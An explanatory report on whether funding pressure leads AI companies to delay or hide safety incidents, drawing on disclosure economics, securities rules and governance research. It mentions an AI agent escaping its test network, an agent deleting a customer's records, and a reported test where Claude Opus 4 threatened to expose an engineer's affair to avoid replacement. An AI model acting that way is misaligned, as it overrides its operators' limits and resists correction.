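# How investor and funder pressure shapes disclosure of safety incidents at AI companies

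## Safety incidents, disclosure and the people who fund AI companies

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits its operator had set. Disclosure means telling anyone outside the company about it, whether the people it hurt, an investor, a government agency or the general public. The best-known independent AI developers decide what to disclose while spending more than they take in. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is unprofitable under standard accounting rules, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to press reports cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Funders, meaning anyone whose money the company needs, have to cover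 the shortfall, and a funder who hears that a model has failed may offer less or withdraw.

That gives a company an obvious motive to keep quiet. It is harder to establish whether companies act on this motive, because they also have legal and bureaucratic reasons for silence, and because hiding bad news from investors is itself risky.

### What counts as an incident

Researchers and governments have not agreed on one definition of an AI safety incident. Perset and Aranda (2024) proposed an influential one in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies. They sorted events by whether harm had occurred. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. The harm may be to people's physical or mental health, the running of critical infrastructure,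 legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, therefore counts as a hazard.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes incidents from hazards differently. It counts near misses as incidents, along with events that caused harm, and uses "hazard" only for a flaw that has not yet had effects outside the system, whereas the other scheme uses the word for an event.

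Two hypothetical cases show how the choice of definition affects what counts as an incident. In the first, a hospital's AI tool proposes ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a pharmacist spots the error before the patient takes anything. This is a hazard under the OECD's definitions but an incident under Wei and Heim's. In the second, a developer tests a coding agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) inside a closed network, and the agent finds a way out, looks around a stranger's server and stops. Nobody loses anything. This is probably also a hazard under the OECD's definitions, though a lawyer might argue that the intrusion itself harmed someone's property or rights. It is plainly a safety incident in the sense given at the start, because the agent broke a limit that its operator had set.

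A company that adopted the OECD's vocabulary could therefore truthfully report no AI incidents in a year when both of these things happened. The OECD's definition also covers matters that few engineers would consider safety issues. Perset and Aranda give the example of training a model on proprietary information, which could infringe copyright before anyone has used the model. Comparing two companies' incident counts is of little use unless readers know which definition each company used, and the laws that require reports use yet other definitions.

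### From the event to public knowledge

News of an incident usually reaches the public in steps. First someone discovers it, perhaps a customer or an engineer reading logs. The company then classifies the incident, tells some outsiders, and may eventually publish an account. The table follows an invented case, in which an AI agent deletes a customer's records, and gives ordinary reasons why each step might be delayed.

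| Step | Date | Why this step may run late |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the records | March 1 | |
| An engineer notices the deletion in the logs | March 20 | Thin monitoring, or damage visible only to the customer |
| The safety team classifies it as a safety incident | April 2 | Dispute over the cause, or reluctance to put "harm" in writing |
| The company tells the customer | April 5 | Legal review, or uncertainty about which customers the agent affected |
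| The company tells a regulator | April 10 | Doubt about whether the law requires a report |
| The company publishes an account | June 30 | Unfinished repairs, a customer's wish for privacy, or commercial timing |

The discovery delay, from the event to the company's finding it, is 19 days. The notification delay, from the finding to when a given outsider hears, is 16 days for the customer, 21 for the regulator and 102 for the public. A reader who has only the published account and the date of the event sees a single gap of 121 days, and might suspect the company of withholding the news for four months. The company had known for a little over three months, and it told the customer, who was most affected, about two weeks after finding out.

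A long delay in discovering an incident is poor evidence of investor pressure, because managers cannot time an announcement around a funding round before they know about the incident. But the delay is not quite evidence against investor pressure either, because a company in a hurry to please investors might spend on new products and neglect monitoring. It would then discover its failures late without anyone having decided to hide them.

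Classification gets less attention than the other steps, but many incidents can go unrecorded there. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that companies avoid written records of harm because people who sue them can obtain those records in court. Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model. These hold some of the same information without using the word "incident". The legal threat is real. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and the result could affect about two thousand similar suits. McGregor argues from long experience and does not count how many companies behave this way, but the argument suggests that a company may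 leave an incident unrecorded because it fears lawsuits, without any pressure from investors.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that does not add to liability. This could well make products safer, but it would leave outsiders knowing no more than before.

Slow discovery, lawful silence and concealment look alike from outside. In slow discovery, the company does not know what happened. In lawful silence, it knows but does not tell a given outsider, and no law or contract requires it to. In concealment, it knows and either takes steps to keep the news from someone entitled to it or tells a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A company can move from lawful silence to concealment with a single statement. For example, its managers might lawfully say nothing about an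 escaped agent in May, then assure investors in June that its agents have always stayed inside their test environments.

### Who hears, and what they can do with the news

The people affected by an incident have the most direct use for news of it. A customer that has lost records can restore a backup, switch off the agent, warn its own clients and ask for compensation. These steps quickly become less useful, so telling a victim two weeks late may be more serious than telling the public three months late.

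Investors can change the price they will pay for shares, or refuse to buy. Those who already own shares can sell them if a market exists, press managers to fix the problem, or sue if the company misled them. Investors need enough detail to judge cost and likelihood, but they do not usually need to know how the agent got out.

Regulators can investigate, order changes, impose penalties and warn others. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and found a tension between learning from failures to prevent them recurring and holding someone accountable for the harm. Reporting systems that attempt both are rare, because a pilot or engineer who expects a fine will not volunteer a report. Aviation deals with this partly by offering many ways to report, including at least eight voluntary programs that the US Federal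 Aviation Administration runs for different groups of workers.

When a company discloses a safety incident, other developers can check whether their own systems have the same fault. They need technical detail to do this, but an attacker would want the same detail, so there are decent reasons to tell rival laboratories privately before telling everyone. Companies also have a less admirable reason to tell rivals nothing, because they are reluctant to give competitors useful knowledge.

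The public can choose other products, vote, and press regulators to act. Journalists and researchers can compare companies if they have enough information. Much of their information comes from public collections. McGregor's database relies on public submissions, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches the web for media reports. Wei and Heim say such databases make risks more visible but often lack the information needed to learn from incidents, and lack support from companies. The collections also miss incidents that never become known outside the company, so they are weak evidence that companies disclose everything or that they hide a great deal.

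### Where the money comes from

A private company is one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. It raises money in funding rounds, each time selling new shares to a fairly small group of investors at a negotiated price. The company's valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares.

By early November 2026, OpenAI had closed on the first $11 billion of a funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The buyers included SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. OpenAI had originally sought up to $30 billion at $1.5 trillion. Managers care about the valuation because a lower one dilutes existing shareholders, often including staff. Raising $30 billion means handing over about 2 percent of the company at $1.5 trillion and 2.4 percent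 at $1.25 trillion, where the extra 0.4 percent is worth $5 billion. Reuters mentioned a general cooling of sentiment toward AI companies but no safety incident, so the lower price illustrates the financial stakes rather than the cost of an incident.

Funders come in several kinds, and they do not all want or know the same things:

- Venture investors buy into private companies and hope to sell at a higher price later. They learn what their contracts entitle them to learn, plus whatever managers choose to tell them.
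- Corporate partners, such as the large cloud companies, may invest in a developer and also sell it computing power or resell its models. Microsoft has played this part for OpenAI.
- Lenders want repayment. Anthropic had taken on $6.2 billion of debt before it listed, as Ortutay reported.
- Public shareholders own shares that trade on an exchange, and rely mostly on what the company files and announces.
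- Donors and governments can matter too. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that lived on donations, and governments put money in through state investment funds, grants and contracts.

A successful funding round does not end a company's dependence on investors. Under leases and other deals that it has already signed, Anthropic must eventually pay $900 billion for infrastructure and computing power, and $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months. Ortutay judged that the company would probably run through its cash quickly unless it could raise more. A company in that position raises money so often that almost any incident will fall shortly before some kind of fundraising. That timing alone is therefore weak evidence that the fundraising shaped what the company said.

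### Private and listed companies

A public, or listed, company has shares that anyone can buy on an exchange. A company first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). To do this in the United States, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Most domestic companies use Form S-1, which includes the prospectus, a document describing the company and its risks for potential buyers. A company may submit a draft confidentially, so that SEC staff read it before investors do.

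Companies must keep filing reports after they list their shares. The SEC's investor guide *Form 10-K* describes that form as an annual overview of the company's business and financial condition, with audited accounts. Companies also file quarterly reports on Form 10-Q and report major events sooner on Form 8-K. They generally have four business days to file a Form 8-K after an event that requires one, according to the companion guide *Form 8-K*. Only events on a specified list trigger the requirement, and an AI model's misbehaviour is not automatically one of them. Disclosure often depends on whether news is "material", meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would likely consider it important.

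As of early December 2026, most of the leading American AI developers are publicly traded or belong to a publicly traded parent. Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have been public for years, and AI is one of several businesses at each company. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, began trading on June 12 after raising about $75 billion, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*.

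Anthropic followed on November 19. It had filed its confidential draft at the start of June (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*), and it sold its shares at $83 each in an offering of about $81 billion, the largest on record. The first trade was at $111.50, and by mid-afternoon the price was around $95, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). When shares move that much in a day, only unusually dramatic safety news would noticeably affect the price. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to balance shareholders' interests against its stated mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios suggested that some investors might value the shares lower for that reason.

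OpenAI confirmed in June that it had filed confidentially to go public (Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*). *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reported in September that Altman, the chief executive, had ruled out a listing that year, citing AI safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). The same article reported that OpenAI had cut its funding round to at most $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Public information doesn't show how much safety concerns and weak investor demand each contributed to the delay.

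For now, OpenAI does not have to file public 10-K or 8-K reports. Outsiders learn about even its basic finances mainly through leaks, often in measures that do not follow standard accounting, as Forlini pointed out. SEC staff have had a draft of its registration statement since June, and the investors OpenAI is asking for money in the meantime have to rely on what the company tells them privately.

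## Why a company that is raising money may gain from delay

Investors who rely on a company's own account can still draw conclusions from what it leaves out. If most developers publish a safety record and one does not, an investor may wonder why and offer less for its shares. Economists showed around 1980 that, under strict assumptions, this suspicion can push a company to reveal even bad news, because investors would assume something worse if it kept quiet. They call this unraveling. If this held for AI companies, a company raising money would gain nothing by waiting.

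### The unraveling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a standard version of the argument in 1981. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, later reviewed the theory, and began by asking the reader to imagine buying shares in a new public offering. The company's officers present audited accounts, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of their technology. They choose what goes into the presentation, and the buyer has to guess what they left out. For the buyer to guess correctly, six things must be true:

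1. The company knows its bad news, or knows that it has none.
2. Investors know that the company knows.
3. The company can prove whatever it discloses. It may stay silent, but it cannot lie.
4. Disclosure costs nothing.
5. The company wants the highest possible price now.
6. Investors are suitably suspicious of silence.

Suppose three AI developers look identical to investors. One has had no safety incidents and is worth $100 billion, one has had a minor incident and is worth $95 billion, and one has had a serious incident and is worth $80 billion. If all three stay silent, investors will pay the average for each, about $91.7 billion. The company with no incidents is worth more than that, so it proves its record is clean. Investors now know that any silent company has had an incident, and they will pay only $87.5 billion for one. The company with the minor incident is worth more than that,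 so it discloses too. Investors can then infer that the last company had the serious incident, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

Full voluntary disclosure has to start with the company that has nothing to hide, and in AI safety that company may struggle to prove its record. A developer can produce logs to prove that an agent escaped, but to prove that none did, it would have to convince outsiders that its monitoring would have caught an escape. If it can't, investors cannot distinguish it from the other companies, and the process never begins. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) takes it as given that sellers in many markets do not disclose everything in this way, and treats the reason as one of its three main theoretical questions.

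### When investors cannot tell whether the company knows

In 1985 Ronald Dye dropped the premise that investors know the company is informed. In his model, some companies have no news and cannot prove it, so a company with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. This fits AI incidents fairly well, since companies discover some incidents late.

A simple case shows how much a company can hide. Its value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. With probability q the company has not learned its own value; otherwise it knows the value exactly. An informed company discloses values above some cut-off x and hides the rest. Investors who meet a silent company therefore have two possibilities to weigh:

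- The company is uninformed. This has probability q, and such companies are worth 1/2 on average.
- The company is informed and hiding a value below x. This has probability (1 − q)x, and such companies are worth x/2 on average.

Investors pay the weighted average:

price of a silent company = [q/2 + (1 − q)x²/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)x]

A company worth exactly x must do equally well by speaking or keeping quiet, so this price must equal x. Rearranging gives

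(1 − q)x²/2 + qx − q/2 = 0

and the positive solution is x = √q ÷ (1 + √q). Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give a more general equation, adapted from work by Jung and Kwon in 1988. It reduces to this one when values are uniform and disclosure is free.

| Chance that the company is uninformed (q) | The company hides values below (x) | Chance that a silent company really knows nothing |
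|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 32% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% |

Even when investors think there is only a 10% chance that a company is uninformed, roughly the worst quarter of informed companies keep quiet. This lowers what investors offer uninformed companies, because investors cannot tell them apart from companies that are hiding something. Uninformed companies are worth 0.5 on average, but at q = 50% investors offer them only 0.41.

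Jung and Kwon showed that a company can hide less as investors grow more confident that it has news. A reporter's question or a rumor among customers might raise that confidence. If it moved investors from the first row of the table to the second, informed companies worth between 0.24 and 0.41 would begin to disclose. Managers who disclose an incident the day after a leak may be doing so only because investors have become less willing to believe they have no news, rather than because they have had a change of heart.

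Real companies can also disclose only part of what they know. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes an earlier model by Shin in which the informed party can disclose any part of its evidence. A developer could publish three small incidents and omit a fourth, and readers might take the list for a full record. The age of the evidence matters too. In the model in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), sellers know the truth only as of their last check. Those with recent checks pay to certify the results, and those with old ones stay silent. By the same logic, a developer would show investors its latest review of its agents if the review was a week old, but would not mention it if it was a year old.

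Dye's model alone gives a company no reason to avoid looking for incidents. A company that looks in secret can publish what it likes and hide the rest, so looking never lowers its price. Investors also allow for hiding, so the average price across all companies stays at 0.5 whatever q is.

A company has less incentive to search for safety incidents than to learn its value in the model, because a search turns up mostly bad news and "we found nothing" is hard to prove, which leaves little good news to publish. Knowing about incidents also creates legal exposure, since a manager can only conceal an escape he or she knows about. And if investors can see that a company monitors its systems closely, they will trust its silence less. In the model, when q falls from 50% to 10%, the price of a silent company falls from 0.41 to 0.24. A company that suspects its record is worse than investors believe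 would therefore prefer that investors not see it searching.

### When disclosure is costly

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model instead makes disclosure costly. Every company knows its value, and investors know that it does, but a company that discloses loses an amount c. With values again uniform from 0 to 1, a company at the cut-off x gets x − c by disclosing and x/2, the average value of the companies below the cut-off, by staying silent. These are equal when x = 2c, so at a cost of 0.1 every company worth less than 0.2 stays silent. Adding the same cost to Dye's case with q = 10% raises the cut-off from 0.24 to about 0.35.

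For an AI developer, c might include engineers' time, lawsuits from people harmed by the incident, and the risk of helping rivals or attackers. Bertomeu and colleagues treat all such obstacles as one random cost, which the company knows and investors can only estimate. They model a company with no news as one whose cost of disclosure is infinite.

Two of their findings are reasons not to expect general silence. First, disclosure costs do not always prevent unraveling. If very large losses are common enough, investors will pay so little for a silent company that even one with bad news would rather bear the cost and disclose it. AI companies might therefore disclose more when investors fear that silence hides a catastrophe than when they worry about minor faults. Second, Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' voluntary earnings forecasts and found that many were bad news, which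 the older models would rule out. The researchers could account for this if disclosure costs were high on average but varied considerably between companies, so that some had low costs.

### What a funding round adds

When a company sells new shares, a high price is worth a definite amount of money to its existing owners. Suppose investors believe a company is worth $100 billion and pay $10 billion for new shares. The managers know of a safety incident that makes it worth only $95 billion, but they say nothing until the round has closed.

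| | Managers disclose before the round | Managers wait until after the round |
|---|---|---|
| Value that investors assume before paying | $95 billion | $100 billion |
| New investors' stake | 9.52% | 9.09% |
| True value, including the new cash | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| Old holders' part | $95 billion | $95.45 billion |
| New investors' part | $10 billion | $9.55 billion |

Delaying disclosure moves about $455 million from the new investors to the existing shareholders. This is the hidden loss ($5 billion) multiplied by the stake sold (9.09 percent).

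Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that someone exposes the concealment and a penalty follows. The old holders still gain on average from waiting if a fifth of the penalty is less than $455 million, so a penalty below about $2.27 billion does not deter them, assuming they bear all of it. If the company pays, the new investors bear 9.09 percent through their shares, and the penalty would have to reach $2.5 billion. Statutory fines for late reporting would need to be on that scale to deter delay by themselves.

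The gain is smaller when a company sells only a small stake. In a round of $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, roughly what OpenAI has recently sought, new investors would bear about 1.6 percent of any hidden loss. Passing on that share looks like a rather weak motive for delay. A company that spends more than it earns probably has more to fear from investors postponing or withdrawing, because it would then lack the whole sum.

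Managers of a company that is raising money need to keep a safety incident quiet only for the few weeks until the money arrives, and they could easily attribute the delay to legal review.

An investor wants to know about an incident before buying but may prefer that it stay private afterwards. Suppose the company in the example raises another $10 billion at a supposed value of $110 billion, again without disclosing the incident. All the earlier holders together gain about $417 million at the expense of the latest buyers. The first-round investors get about $38 million of this, far less than the $455 million they lost, and they might well prefer to sue. But a fund that hopes to sell its whole stake soon has much more to lose from a public announcement. Such a fund might press managers hard for a private account of the incident without pushing for public disclosure.

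Legal liability can change these calculations, though not always in the expected direction. *Damages and Materiality* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) reviews several models of liability, including one by Choi and Spier about fundraising. In that model, companies with poor projects hide what they know, so investors can't distinguish them from companies that are truly uninformed. As liability grows stronger, more of the companies with poor projects give up trying to raise money.

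Dye, however, found in 2017 that higher damages can lead to less disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation pay more for a silent company, which makes silence more attractive. In the uniform example with q = 50%, suppose that courts always learn the truth and make a company that hid its value repay half of what buyers overpaid. The cut-off then rises from 0.41 to about 0.45.

Gietzmann and Ostaszewski reply that this result depends on a single sale. In their model, managers receive private news at random times between mandatory reports. They can switch from hiding bad news to reporting everything, and higher damages can make them switch sooner. Arguably, Dye's model better fits a private company closing one funding round, and theirs better fits a listed company that reports every quarter.

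### Reasons to tell investors early

Managers do often volunteer bad news. Douglas Skinner argued in 1994 that they announce poor earnings early because shareholders sue over late surprises, and because analysts and fund managers stop trusting executives who surprise them. McGregor's argument that companies avoid writing down incidents for fear of lawsuits can also be true, because customers and other victims sue over the harm itself, and an early announcement may help them do so. A developer with few outside shareholders and many users would mostly face lawsuits of this second kind.

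Reputation matters more to a company that expects to raise money from investors repeatedly. In the dilution example, a loss of trust could take the place of a legal penalty. With a 20 percent chance of exposure, a loss of trust that lowered the company's value by about 2.4 percent would cancel the gain from waiting. That is a low threshold, and managers who planned to raise money every year would probably take the risk into account.

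Business customers give a company another reason to be candid, because they pay for reliability. A hospital or bank that learns of a hidden failure from someone else may cancel its contract, and the company then loses revenue as well as investors' trust. Goldman (2025) argued in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that hiding test results would breed mistrust and slow AI adoption. Goldman was responding to Anthropic's 120-page safety report on its model Claude Opus 4. In a test with a fictional scenario, the model was given information that engineers planned to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It frequently threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead.

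Many people on social media attacked Anthropic for what it had published, and Goldman worried that other companies would respond by disclosing less. The article's examples of thin disclosure are not evidence of this effect because they happened before the attacks. Google had published a safety document weeks after releasing a model in March, and OpenAI had released a model without one in April. There is also no obvious sign that the episode hurt Anthropic with investors. The company was worth about $60 billion at the time, and it sold about $81 billion of new shares eighteen months later. It might have raised more with a less striking report, but its candor did not prevent it from raising money.

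A good reputation may also give a company more time before it has to disclose bad news. Mukherjee, Wang and Okur, in *Trust, but Verify* (2025), found that highly able managers tended to delay bad news, and that those who supply capital accepted the delays more readily when the company's culture showed strong integrity. They measured culture by applying machine learning to corporate communications, which is at best a rough measure of people's honesty. Still, if the finding extends to AI, investors might wait most patiently for news from the developers with the best reputations for safety.

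### How companies in general handle bad news

Researchers usually cannot see what managers know or when they learned it, so Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, compared how share prices reacted to good and bad announcements. The announcements included dividend changes and revised management forecasts, according to *The Effect of News*, a review of their work. If managers let good news leak out immediately but hold back bad news until it passes some threshold, bad announcements should surprise investors more, and prices should fall more on bad news than they rise on good. The study found this pattern and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news.

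A stronger price reaction to bad news is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of the hoarding that Kothari and colleagues describe. In a model by Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2011), managers with a long-term stake in the company disclose both very good and very bad news, and prices still react more strongly to the bad.

Bao, Kim and colleagues, in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, used a different signal that managers privately held bad news, namely unusually high short selling. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them in the hope that the price will fall. The researchers checked whether these companies had issued earnings guidance or filed 8-K reports. They also concluded that managers generally withhold bad news, though less where the risk of lawsuits was higher and more where managers had more reason to support the share price. This last result is the most relevant to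 investor pressure, although it concerns listed companies and ordinary business news.

Managers' own pay may be part of the reason for delay. *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* notes that some earlier studies link share-based pay to more disclosure, while others suggest that it tempts managers to hide bad news because they fear a short-term drop in the share price. The temptation should be greater when managers can sell their shares soon.

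Managers may also wait for a convenient moment. *Peter DeMarzo* (2012), an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes research suggesting that executives report good news quickly but hold bad news until other bad news floods the media. An AI company might similarly find it easier to admit that an agent escaped if a rival admits the same thing that week. Disclosures that cluster in this way would not prove that anyone had waited, since rivals with similar systems may have similar failures at about the same time.

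Cyberattacks are a closer comparison to AI safety incidents. Both are technical failures that outsiders rarely see, and investigators can often work out afterwards when the company discovered them. Amir, Levi and Livne studied attacks on listed American companies between 2010 and 2015, and summarized the results in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They separated attacks that companies disclosed themselves from those that companies knew about but withheld until an outsider found them.

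| | Fall in share value over three days | Fall in share value over a month |
|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed the attack | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| The company withheld it and an outsider found it | 1.5% | 3.56% |

When companies had known about an attack for at least 14 days before it was discovered, their share prices fell 4.83 percent over the month. Amir and colleagues concluded that companies hide the more severe attacks they suffer. Using Dye's model, they estimated that managers disclose an attack only once investors already think there is about a 40 percent chance that one has happened.

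Such a price fall could partly reflect investors punishing the company for the concealment, as the researchers acknowledged. They therefore also compared companies' own damage estimates and an index of severity based on the kind of data stolen, the number of records and the source of the breach. On both measures, the withheld attacks again appeared more severe. However, outsiders are more likely to notice large attacks. Small attacks that companies hid and nobody found are missing from the data, so the withheld group might look severe even if managers had chosen what to hide at random.

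In the dilution example, a 2.4 percent loss of value would make waiting unprofitable. The gap between the two monthly falls is slightly larger, at 2.84 percentage points. If the whole gap were punishment for hiding attacks, managers would do better to disclose them. But the researchers think it mostly reflects worse attacks, in which case investors punish concealment much less and waiting may still be profitable.

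Companies that withheld news of attacks had fewer analysts following them, weaker governance and a lower risk of litigation. Yet according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, the real reason for silence is probably lawsuits, which follow almost every disclosed attack. Both could be true if every company is tempted to hide a breach to avoid being sued over it, but only those whose shareholders are likely to sue are deterred by the risk of being sued for hiding it.

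A year later, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading at companies that had withheld news of attacks. Managers were more likely to trade on the news where disclosure was left to their judgment than where state law clearly required it. This supports the idea that some managers understood that the attacks would lower the share price. However, the study extends the same group's earlier work and is not an independent replication. None of these studies tested whether companies stayed quiet because they were about to raise money, and there is even less evidence on how markets react to AI incidents.

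### Secrecy toward investors and secrecy toward rivals

A company may also withhold information because competitors would learn from it. This is the kind of cost Verrecchia described, and it would exist even if the company did not need more money from investors. One unusually well-documented case comes from Anthropic, though it concerns research progress rather than a safety incident.

From August to late October 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of the METR staff involved judged that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out the terms of the arrangement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could reveal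 that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help other developers move faster.

METR published its assessment on November 5, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, but the contents give little support to the suspicion that the company had investors in mind. Many buyers of AI shares would like to hear about rapid progress, and Anthropic let METR publish the headline estimate. It also did not prevent an unwelcome conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models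 had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The stated reason for the redactions is credible, although outsiders cannot check it without seeing what Anthropic removed.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their operators' control. Except where the report noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Details of how to speed up research would help a rival more than most findings about misbehaving agents, so competitive secrecy could explain the difference. But Anthropic was also much closer to its stock offering in the fall than in the winter, and this may have played a part.

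Competition is a weaker explanation for the wording of an earlier document. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Knowing this would hardly help a rival build a better model. However, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so ordinary caution may explain the public wording. Nothing known about the episode connects it to investors.

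One way to separate the two motives is to look at whom a company will tell in confidence. A developer that fears only its rivals can give the details to a regulator, or to prospective investors who have signed a confidentiality agreement, while one that fears for its valuation will want to keep them from those investors above all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, but urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. Legislators could do that without helping competitors, provided they kept the document to themselves.

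## How funders influence decisions inside a private AI company

Investors can ask a private company almost anything before they invest. Afterwards, they depend on their contracts and on the managers' willingness to talk. A listed company publishes annual and quarterly reports that everyone receives at the same time, but a private company doesn't have to publish any. Its contracts with investors therefore largely determine which of them learn about a safety incident and what they can do with that information.

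### What investors' contracts provide

In *Startup Governance*, the legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman (2019) wrote that the lead investor in a funding round typically negotiates a seat on the board of directors, which supervises the managers and can replace the chief executive. Founders' share of board seats tends to fall with each round. In one sample that Pollman cites, they held 34 percent of seats after the first round of venture funding and 21 percent after the second. Ewens and Malenko likewise found that founders typically control the board at first, then share control with investors while an independent director holds the deciding vote, and finally lose control to the investors.

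Investors also negotiate vetoes over particular decisions, such as a sale of the company. Some late-stage investors can block a stock offering. This veto gives managers a reason to consult the investor before announcing anything that might disrupt the offering, though it does not let the investor forbid the announcement of a safety incident.

Information rights entitle an investor to regular accounts and often to inspect the company's records. These rights mostly cover finances, and an AI agent could escape its test environment without affecting the quarterly figures. Many investors in a large private company have no director on its board, and an investor who only receives accounts is less likely to hear of such an incident than one with a director.

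Staged funding gives investors more leverage. Startups usually sell a new class of shares every 12 to 24 months, and existing investors can decline to buy. Some investors also pay a promised sum in installments. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, some of which depends on milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Public accounts don't list the milestones. If they concern revenue or product launches, an incident that forced Anthropic to withdraw a model could delay a payment.

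A cloud company that invests in a developer may also supply the developer's computing power, and the developer cannot quickly move a large training run to another supplier's chips. In principle, this dependence gives the supplier more influence than its shares do. There is little public evidence of a supplier using that influence over a safety incident, partly because the contracts are mostly confidential.

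Late investors sometimes obtain protection against a low share price, which can make bad news unusually costly for other shareholders. Pollman gives the example of the payments company Square, whose last private investors paid $15.46 a share for 9.7 million shares, on terms that promised them at least $18.56 a share in a stock offering. Square went public at $9. To make up the difference, it would have had to give those investors about 10.3 million extra shares, worth about $93 million, diluting the holdings of founders, staff and earlier investors. If managers bound by a similar promise disclosed an incident just before an offering, the share price would fall and they would own less of the company.

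### Why investors with power may not use it

Pollman asked why so many startup boards had missed serious misconduct, even though investors with board seats should be good at discovering trouble. Pollman suggested that board members had reasons not to look very hard.

Directors need the valuation to keep rising, because a lower one dilutes existing holders and makes employees' stock options worthless. They are therefore likely to put growth ahead of internal controls unless weak controls threaten a profitable sale or stock offering. They are also busy. Pollman cites a count of 24 venture investors who each sat on the boards of at least nine technology startups, including one who sat on 18. The most promising startups can choose their investors, so a director known for asking awkward questions may not be invited into the next deal.

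Pollman writes in *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that a few very successful companies produce most of a venture fund's returns, so fund managers often worry less about losing money on one company than about missing the next big winner. An investor who thinks this way might tolerate a poor safety record without asking the company to hide it.

Pollman warns that nobody knows how common these failures are, because the public mostly learns of them through leaks and lawsuits. The reasoning also fits the leading AI developers imperfectly, because their investors have faced plenty of competition for shares but have had unusually few formal powers.

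### Theranos: investors who did not ask

Theranos, founded by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed it could run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger. It raised $900 million and reached a valuation of $9 billion before reporters revealed that its device was unreliable.

Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, heard about the problems from their own staff. Tyler Shultz, an employee whose grandfather George Shultz was a director, wrote to Holmes in 2014 about failed quality checks and misleading use of test data. Balwani replied scornfully, and Shultz resigned. He also complained to New York State's public health laboratory under an assumed name, and later spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory, had seen the device repeatedly fail its quality checks. She left in 2014 and wrote to the federal regulator of clinical laboratories the following year.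 Its inspectors then found conditions that put patients in immediate jeopardy.

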